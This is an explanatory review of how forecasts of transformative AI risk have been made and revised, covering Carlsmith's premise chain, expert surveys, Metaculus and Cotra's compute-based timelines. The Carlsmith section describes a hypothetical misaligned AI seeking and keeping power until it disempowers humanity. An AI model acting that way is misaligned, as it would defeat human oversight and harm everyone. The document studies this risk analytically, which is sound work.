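# How forecasts of risk from transformative AI have been revised, and what explains the errors

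## What a forecast of AI risk claims and how it can be wrong

Forecasts of risk from transformative AI estimate when AI will reach a stated level of ability, how fast it will improve after that, and how likely it is to do great harm. Researchers have made such forecasts since the 1950s. Some gave a date, some gave a probability of human extinction, and many gave an argument without numbers. By late 2026, enough had happened to check many of these forecasts, and some forecasters had already changed their figures.

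*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term from expert surveys, means machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Some older surveys used a looser definition, under which machines need only carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date when a stated level of AI arrives. People often quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance of arrival. *Superintelligence* is an AI system, or set of systems, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

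*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two ways forecasters measure the speed of AI takeoff. Language models drafted most of the review's text and human researchers checked it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with a fast one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used economic growth instead. In his slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it first doubles over a single year, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. The same events can count as fast by one measure and slow by the other, for instance if AI improves quickly inside a laboratory that has not yet released it.

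The date in a forecast can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

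### A chain of claims

A figure such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI" combines at least five claims. The first is about when the relevant systems will arrive, and the second is about the takeoff that follows. The third is about alignment, or whether developers can make the systems pursue the goals they intend. The fourth is about exposure, or how widely people deploy the systems and how much control over money, infrastructure or weapons people give them. The fifth is about harm, or how much damage follows and whether anyone contains it.

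People who dismiss the risk reject different links in the argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of these experts, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, which is an objection to the arrival date. The survey also found that 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, which concerns alignment, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, which concerns harm. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited replied, so the percentages indicate the variety of objections more reliably than how common each one is. Field also quotes prominent researchers whose probabilities of catastrophe range from effectively zero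 to 99%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is the clearest worked example of such a chain. Joseph Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He considered one route to disaster, in which a capable system with the wrong objectives might try to take power from people and keep it, because power helps with almost any objective. He limited the argument to what he called APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they have a reasonably accurate model of what gaining power would do for them.

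His premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems: 65%. Carlsmith took this from colleagues' investigations, expert opinion and his own judgement, and did not argue for it in the report.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%. His doubt was mainly that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.
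3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%. He expected full alignment to be very difficult. He was much less sure about alignment good enough for the situations a system would actually meet, and he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
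5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that do not fit every premise.

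Because the probabilities are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, but raising one to certainty has a different effect depending on the premise. Certainty about premise 6 would raise the total only to 5.4%, and certainty about premise 1 to 7.9%, while certainty about either premise 3 or premise 5 would raise it to nearly 13%. Someone who accepts the structure and wants to argue for a much higher total therefore has to argue mostly about alignment and about whether people could contain a failure. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

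Carlsmith also listed ways that multiplying probabilities like this can mislead. A person may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat linked premises as if they were independent. The number of premises also matters, because someone who never gives any premise more than 90% cannot end up above about 53% with six premises, or 35% with ten. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had tried to keep the two versions consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence.

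Bates makes a different criticism in *Dissolving AI Risk*, arguing that proper analysis of the uncertainty makes low-risk worlds more likely than people think. For example, suppose the probability of premise 3 is either 5% or 75%, and each is equally likely. The average is still 40% and the overall risk still about 5%, but that 5% is an average of two cases, one where the risk is 0.6% and one where it is nearly 10%.

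### Why the estimate doubled

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no new probabilities for the individual premises. Greater confidence in arrival (premise 1) cannot alone explain the change, since even certainty about it would have raised his estimate only to 7.9%. He must have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises.

In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he had been bothered by what his estimates implied. A 65% chance that APS systems arrive and a 5% chance of catastrophe imply about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe once the systems exist. When he tried to picture himself facing a machine that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel that safe. He concluded that he had underrated the danger partly because it was distant and abstract. He had noticed this inconsistency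 among his own beliefs fairly soon after publication.

Imagined future fear may not be good evidence, as Carlsmith himself points out. Someone with a phobia of flying will give a higher chance of a crash once on board, and would be foolish to adopt that number in advance. He calls it a judgement call and sides with his future self, who will have seen more. Imagining his future reaction seems a reasonable way to find an inconsistency between his estimates, but it is much less useful for deciding which estimate was mistaken.

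### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the usual measure of a probability forecast's accuracy. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines it as (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events to which they gave a probability of about 20% should happen.

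*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that calibration can reward someone who only repeats the average rate. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast ten events, and two of the ten happen. Ana says 20% every time, so she is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.16. Ben says 70% for the two that happen and 10% for the eight that do not. His calibration looks worse, because everything he put at 70% happened and nothing he put at 10% did. But he is the more useful forecaster, and his Brier score is 0.026, far better than Ana's.

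A single forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Neither score shows that the forecast was wrong, because events with a true probability of 10% happen one time in ten. Even with twenty independent risks of 10% each, there is about a 12% chance that none of them occurs. *On Individual Risk* (2014) makes the general point that observers can test a person's probabilities "in the large", against frequencies in suitable sets of cases, and then decide how far to trust that person about the next case.

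A single outcome can still give evidence about which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one gave an event a 10% chance and the other gave it 0.1%. If the event happens, the higher forecast gave it a hundred times more probability, which is strong evidence in its favour, though after extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast did better by a factor of only about 1.1, so evidence for the sceptic builds slowly over the years without it.

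The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, an examiner would need on the order of a trillion forecasts under the Brier score. A habit of inflating very small risks is, in practice, undetectable. They add that skill at elections or wars may not carry over to an event with no precedent, and that forecasters have no good theory to put in its place. (In one 2022 tournament the median AI expert's figure for extinction by 2100 was about eight times that of the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record on short-run questions.)

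Their argument is strong against attempts to verify a final extinction figure, but weaker against attempts to verify the intermediate links, where the probabilities are often between 20% and 80% and the outcomes can come sooner. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) recasts Carlsmith's premises as narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for that knowledge now. The final figure is harder to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) states that nobody can show a risk model to be valid without outcomes, and the purpose of the model is to help people avoid those outcomes.

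### Error, revision, condition and prevention

A forecast has resolved badly when its stated probability was far from the known outcome. If someone gave an event a 2% chance of happening by 2025 and it happened, the Brier score is 0.96. Repeated scores like this are evidence of bad judgement, though a single one may be bad luck.

A forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, even if the forecaster has already revised it. Both of Carlsmith's estimates concern 2070, so either may still score better. A revision also doesn't always mean that the old estimate was unreasonable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is going down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile on, the passengers will see a sign if there is no waterfall. If no sign appears, the risk rises to 10%, as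 they should have expected. Larger jumps need more explaining, because a consistent forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that a probability will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold.

Conditional warnings need to be judged separately, because the condition may never be met. Most of the premises in Carlsmith's chain are conditional. If nobody builds APS systems by 2070, his 40% for premise 3 will be untested, and humanity's survival won't show whether alignment was easy. Forecasters can abuse this protection, so a warning deserves credit only if its author can say what would count against it. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher in 2018 who would accept evidence as a reason for concern, but only abstract argument as a reason for comfort. He rejects that approach outright.

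A forecast is hardest to judge when its warning may have prevented the harm it predicted. Carlsmith expected early failures to trigger product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He drew a comparison with nuclear technology, where he suspects that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and more use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. He counts this as some evidence that people can hold back. But he also points to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has collected dire predictions about nuclear weapons as examples of false alarms. The limited spread and use of nuclear weapons fits both readings. To claim prevention, a forecaster should be able to name a decision that the warning changed and give some reason to think that harm would have followed without it. Carlsmith's estimate already allowed for some prevention, since part of his doubt about premise 4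 was that people might respond to early failures in time.

### Overstated and understated

A forecast can also be too high at one link and too low at another, so anyone who calls it overstated or understated needs to say which link they mean.

| Link | The forecast overstated it if | The forecast understated it if |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | the stated level of AI came later than forecast, or never | it came earlier |
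| Takeoff | progress past human level was slower, or more actors shared in it | it was faster, or fewer actors shared in it |
| Alignment | developers found it easier than forecast to give systems the intended goals | they found it harder, or believed they had succeeded when they had not |
| Exposure | people deployed the systems less widely or kept more control | they deployed them more widely or gave up more control |
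| Harm | the damage was smaller, or people contained it | the damage was larger, or it spread |

A forecast of an arrival date has to be judged by its whole distribution. Arrival in 2035 does not refute a median of 2040, because the forecaster gave even odds to arrival by 2040. A claim that something will happen "by 2070" can be confirmed as soon as the event occurs, but it cannot be shown false until 2070 is over.

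Errors at different links can also cancel. Halving Carlsmith's 65% for arrival and doubling his 40% for alignment difficulty leaves the total at 5.1%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on that figure for decades even if one thought the technology would probably never arrive and the other thought it probably would and, if it did, would probably behave as intended.

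## Expert surveys of arrival dates and extinction risk

The most direct way to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to ask the people who work on it. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common objection that AI researchers have always promised it within a generation and have always been wrong. For Open Philanthropy, he traced many early predictions to their original sources and read them in context. He concluded that the researchers' optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it.

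### What early researchers predicted

Some famous forecasts were as bold as their reputation suggests. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted 1978, and by 1970 he had changed his estimate to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

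Other forecasts look weaker in context. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another founder, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so it isn't clear that he meant anything like HLMI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were made up or taken out of context.

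A 1972 survey is better evidence of ordinary expert opinion than the famous predictions are. Muehlhauser reports that 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI answered it. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Most were therefore too early, since the 50 years ended in 2022, but only about a quarter agreed with the famous 20-year predictions. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs for narrow commercial tasks such as configuring computer orders.

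A subtler objection is that forecasters always place human-level AI about the same number of years away. Sarma and colleagues report that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected past predictions and found that they tended to cluster 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. If people in 1970 and in 2010 both answer "about twenty years", we are probably learning what sounds reasonable to them and not much about the technology. Good's dates fit the pattern, since they were roughly 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them.

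Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. We therefore can't tell from this collection what AI researchers in general expected.

### Five surveys since 2012

Surveys of a defined group avoid some of this problem. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) reports one from 2012 and 2013. The researcher Katja Grace then led four larger surveys for the group AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and, according to her explanation in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, kept the questions almost identical. The fourth survey collected its responses in December 2024 but wasn't published until September 2026.

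| Year of survey | Respondents | Milestone | Median date | Median risk of extinction or something similarly bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | No comparable figure |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task (HLMI); every occupation | 2061; 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | The same | 2059; 2164 | 5% on two questions, 10% on one |
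| 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047; 2116 | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| 2024 | 1,580 | The same | 2042; 2098 | 10% on the general question |

The HLMI dates and all the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey. The earlier dates for every occupation come from Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) and from *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The 2012–13 date comes from *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The milestone used in 2012–13 is much easier to reach than HLMI, so the later date in 2016 doesn't show that experts had become more pessimistic about progress.

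The HLMI date moved 19 years earlier over the eight years from 2016 to 2024, so the expected wait fell by 27 years, from 45 to 37, then 24, then 18. The wait has therefore not stayed fixed, although the last two figures fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range. The next survey should again show a wait of about 18 years if researchers have only now settled on the traditional answer, but the wait should keep shrinking if they are responding to real progress.

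These medians depend partly on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three answers, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves to get the median date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls.

Only 15% of the people Grace invited replied in 2023, and 10% in 2024. Researchers concerned about AI may have been more likely to reply, but the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where Grace found the names of people to invite. This may matter more for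 the dates, because the heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the median expert on a separate panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

### How wording changes the answer

The HLMI question covers every task. The occupation question, which follows a list of specific jobs, is about when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date given for occupations was later than the date for tasks by 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It should not have been later, because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

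Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier, while the occupation date moved 26 years later. Both have moved earlier since 2022, so the claim that researchers now expect human-level AI sooner is much better supported than any particular year.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had never considered the question in these terms and made up an answer on the spot. That would also explain a smaller inconsistency. In 2016, respondents asked for the year by which AI had a 50% chance of being able to do a certain image-classification task said 2020, but when the question was how likely this was by 2026, the answer was also 50%.

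Forecast dates are much earlier when the definition is looser. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% said AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years. The definition accounts for only part of the difference, because the poll is small and took place almost two years after the latest AI Impacts survey.

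Wording also affects the risk figures. In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of its extinction question. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability of the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though this outcome can't be more likely than the general one, which includes it. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

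The format of the answer might matter even more. AI Impacts cites an experiment in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believes in a 0.0001% risk and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reply about rounding, but it doesn't show which format gets closer to what people believe.

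It is also unclear what respondents have in mind. People could be disempowered without being killed, and Grace notes that some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents saw AI-generated false information as a substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something else without contradiction.

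Surveys with other thresholds or samples should therefore not go into the same series. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but it defines a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. At a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began, and the median was around 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the high figure partly to self-selection among people who chose to attend.

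### Was the 2016 panel skilled or lucky?

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded these forecasts in 2023, and the 2016 panel did well. Six milestones had come earlier than its medians and six later, and only one result fell outside its 90% range. The panel had correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

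The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than its median forecasts and none arrived later. The panel expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series by 2027, but a program had already reached that level in 2019. ChatGPT achieved five more milestones three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected them to take four to ten years.

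Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task seems, whatever the current year. Suppose one person says "six years" in 2016, another says the same in 2022, and the event happens in 2023. The first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, though both people reasoned the same way. On this account, the 2016 panel was mostly lucky. As evidence, he found that the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years away.

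The dates he lists give this some further support. Of the 32 medians, 15 were exactly ten years ahead in 2016, and 16 were exactly five years ahead in 2022. Respondents seem to have favoured round numbers over detailed estimates.

The score of nine early milestones and none late overstates the 2022 panel's error, because none of the panel's medians fell before 2024. When Alexander graded the forecasts in mid-2023, a milestone could therefore count as early or still open, but not as late. Stronger evidence of error is that the panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. A well-calibrated panel would expect about three such surprises among 32 milestones, although these eight are not independent, because a single product achieved several of them. The strongest evidence against the panel is the weak correlation, about 0.1 to 0.2, between the tasks it expected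 AI to master soonest and those AI did master.

Alexander also writes that the 2022 panel again put the hardest tasks about 50 years away, but his own list contradicts this. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the three milestones that had been most distant in 2016 moved from 2066 to 2037 for proving publishable mathematical theorems, from 2051 to 2027 for matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition, and from 2046 to 2032 for writing a bestselling novel. He treats these changes as outliers, but they show that researchers had changed their minds about what AI would be able to do. The HLMI date then moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which would not have happened if respondents had habitually put it the same number of years away.

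So Alexander seems right that the 2016 results are weak evidence that researchers can predict when AI will reach particular achievements, but he understates how much they revised their views. Some forecasts from the 2023 survey can be tested soon. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch and create a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work.

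### The Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record of accuracy. Its combined forecast gives more weight to people who have forecast well before. Its two questions about general AI both require a system to pass a Turing test by convincing judges that it is human. For the easier question, on "weakly general AI", the system must also pass a US college admissions test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. For the harder one, on the "first general AI system", the other requirements include giving expert-level answers on any subject and assembling a Lego set.

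According to Alexander, the forecast for the easier question started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose by about 15 years, for no reason he could identify. It dropped sharply again around April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a larger model. Some forecasters said PaLM had confirmed that more computing power kept producing better models. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which impressed the public far more, hardly moved the forecast.

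New evidence can justify a large revision, but forecasters who cut twenty years from a forecast, restore fifteen and then cut those fifteen again have probably overreacted at least once. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, suggested in a comment that striking releases also prompt people to rethink their arguments. If so, the date of a revision doesn't show which evidence caused it.

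By 2022 the two forecasts were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They were still in that range in Metaculus's July 2026 question list, at August 2028 for the easier question and October 2032 for the harder one. Both standards are lower than HLMI, but this explains little of the gap between Metaculus and the 2022 survey's median of 2059, because Metaculus forecasters expected only one to five years between systems that met these standards and AI that could beat humans at everything.

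### Why the risk estimates moved less than the dates

From 2016 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5% on most questions. In the 2024 survey, the median for the general question doubled to 10%, but concern probably changed little, since the mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose the higher figure. Across the three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, barely enough to make that the median. In 2023 the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. Concern may still have grown somewhat, since support for a much slower pace of AI development rose from 5% to 9% between the two surveys.

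The general question also has no deadline. Someone who was already confident that HLMI would arrive eventually could move the date from 2059 to 2042 without changing the chance that it ends in disaster, unless the earlier date left too little time to prepare. One version of the question covers the next 100 years, but a median of 2059 was already well within that period. Even in Carlsmith's estimate, which has a deadline, being certain that the technology would arrive by then would have raised the risk by less than three percentage points.

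Another possibility is that many respondents never connected the two answers. In 2023, respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as the whole group, and those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or slightly higher figures. AI Impacts uses the first result to argue that a worried minority did not produce the headline figure, and the argument is convincing. But that result also suggests that 5% is roughly what researchers say before they have thought much about the risk, and there is no particular reason to expect such an estimate to change with the news.

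Real changes in researchers' views could also have cancelled out, if some came to expect AI sooner but also to think it would be easier to control. The surveys can't show whether this happened, because most respondents were different each time. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

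## Arrival dates calculated from the computing power of the brain

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Ajeya Cotra, 2020) calculates an arrival date for transformative AI, whereas survey respondents rarely show how they arrive at theirs. Cotra, working at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, and then when somebody could afford that much. She defined a transformative model as one that makes the economy grow at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%.

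She started from the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. Better algorithms reduce that amount every year, while cheaper chips and larger budgets raise the amount a developer can buy. The forecast date is when a developer can buy as much as is needed. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ FLOP to train.

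### How much computation training might take

The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra based her estimates on it and on the evolution that produced it. She assumed that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times that, to allow for 2020 designs being cruder than the brain.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, because the model has to work through a huge number of examples. For her main estimates, she multiplied the FLOP per second of experience by the length of each example and the number of examples. In one of her illustrations, a model about a tenth the size of a mouse brain learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does. Training it on some 60 billion hour-long examples, at 10¹¹ FLOP per second of experience, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost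 $200 million.

Her biggest uncertainty was the length of each example, which she called the effective horizon length. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines it as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system has made it better or worse. This differs from a *time horizon*, which is the length of task a finished model can complete. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. But a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need examples just as long.

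Cotra also saw ways around this. People can reward each sensible step without waiting for the final result, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a training horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty minutes. She therefore used three ranges of horizon length, alongside three other anchors.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
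|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, examples of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Examples lasting years, but only as many adjustable numbers in the network as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
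| Long horizon | Roughly brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

The lifetime figure shows how much judgement went into these numbers. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person around 3,000 years to read. She then lowered the probability that any amount of computing companies could already afford would be enough, since they would presumably have built such a profitable system if they could. That raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

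For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the nervous system of a nematode worm. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, objects that this leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment in which the animals evolved. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, converted it into computation at the efficiency of a human body, and got an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. This is a fifth of Cotra's estimate, a small correction compared with the thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that her medians span.

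### From an amount of computation to a date

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because researchers can work directly on a benchmark for classifying images but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Her halving times ranged from two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. A halving every two and a half years makes algorithms about 1.3 times as efficient each year.

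She expected the computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years (about 32% growth a year). She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years (about 41% growth a year), up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output.

With these inputs, the model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Scott Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten. Her more conservative settings moved the median to about 2090, and her more aggressive ones moved it to about 2040.

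Because the three growth rates multiply, a small change in one of them can move the date by many years. At Cotra's rates, effective computation grows by a factor of 1.32 × 1.41 × 1.3, or about 2.4, each year. If the requirement is ten orders of magnitude above what developers can afford, the gap closes in 10 ÷ log₁₀(2.4), or about 26 years. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.3, it closes in about 13 years.

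### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra recalled that the 2020 figures had been close to her overall view at the time, though she would have given somewhat different numbers on different days. The revision was therefore a change in her overall forecast, and not only in one model of the date.

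An AI-generated abstract of the update lists three main reasons she moved her forecast earlier: she had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, she thought training on short examples was more promising, and AI had progressed surprisingly fast. The second reason could have mattered a great deal, because the short-horizon median is about three and a half orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon one, a difference of nine years at her original rates. She also gave reasons for delay, including regulation, the huge investments required and the difficulty of turning AI's abilities into economic growth.

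In the comments on the update, readers raised two problems with her inputs. The first was a shortage of data. Her median model needed about 22 trillion training examples, while one estimate put all public text at about 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). New research on the Chinchilla language model also suggested that large models needed more data than she had assumed. The second problem, which turned out to be the serious one, was that newer evidence suggested algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year, rather than every two and a half years, as she had assumed.

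### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander returned to the model in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used data from the research group Epoch AI to check a later version of the model that Tom Davidson built in 2023. Davidson's version included AI speeding up its own development, and his median date was 2043.

Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were close on the growth of spending and the falling price of computation, but ignored changes in the length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, while Epoch estimates 200%, or a factor of 3. Epoch also estimates that the computation used in training grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. Multiplied together, Epoch's two estimates imply that effective computation grows by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

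A simplified version of the calculation shows how much each error matters. The medium-horizon median is about eleven and a half orders of magnitude more than the 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3.

| Rates | Growth in effective computation per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4x | 30 | 2050 |
| Cotra's, but algorithms at 1.7x, as Hernandez and Brown found | 3.1x | 23 | 2043 |
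| Cotra's, but algorithms at Epoch's 3x | 5.6x | 15 | 2035 |
| Cotra's, but computation at Epoch's 3.6x | 4.7x | 17 | 2037 |
| Both of Epoch's | 10.7x | 11 | 2031 |

These dates leave out the faster rise in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the ceilings she set for later years, so the match with her median near 2050 is partly luck. The last row is close to 2030, the date Crox got by putting Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model.

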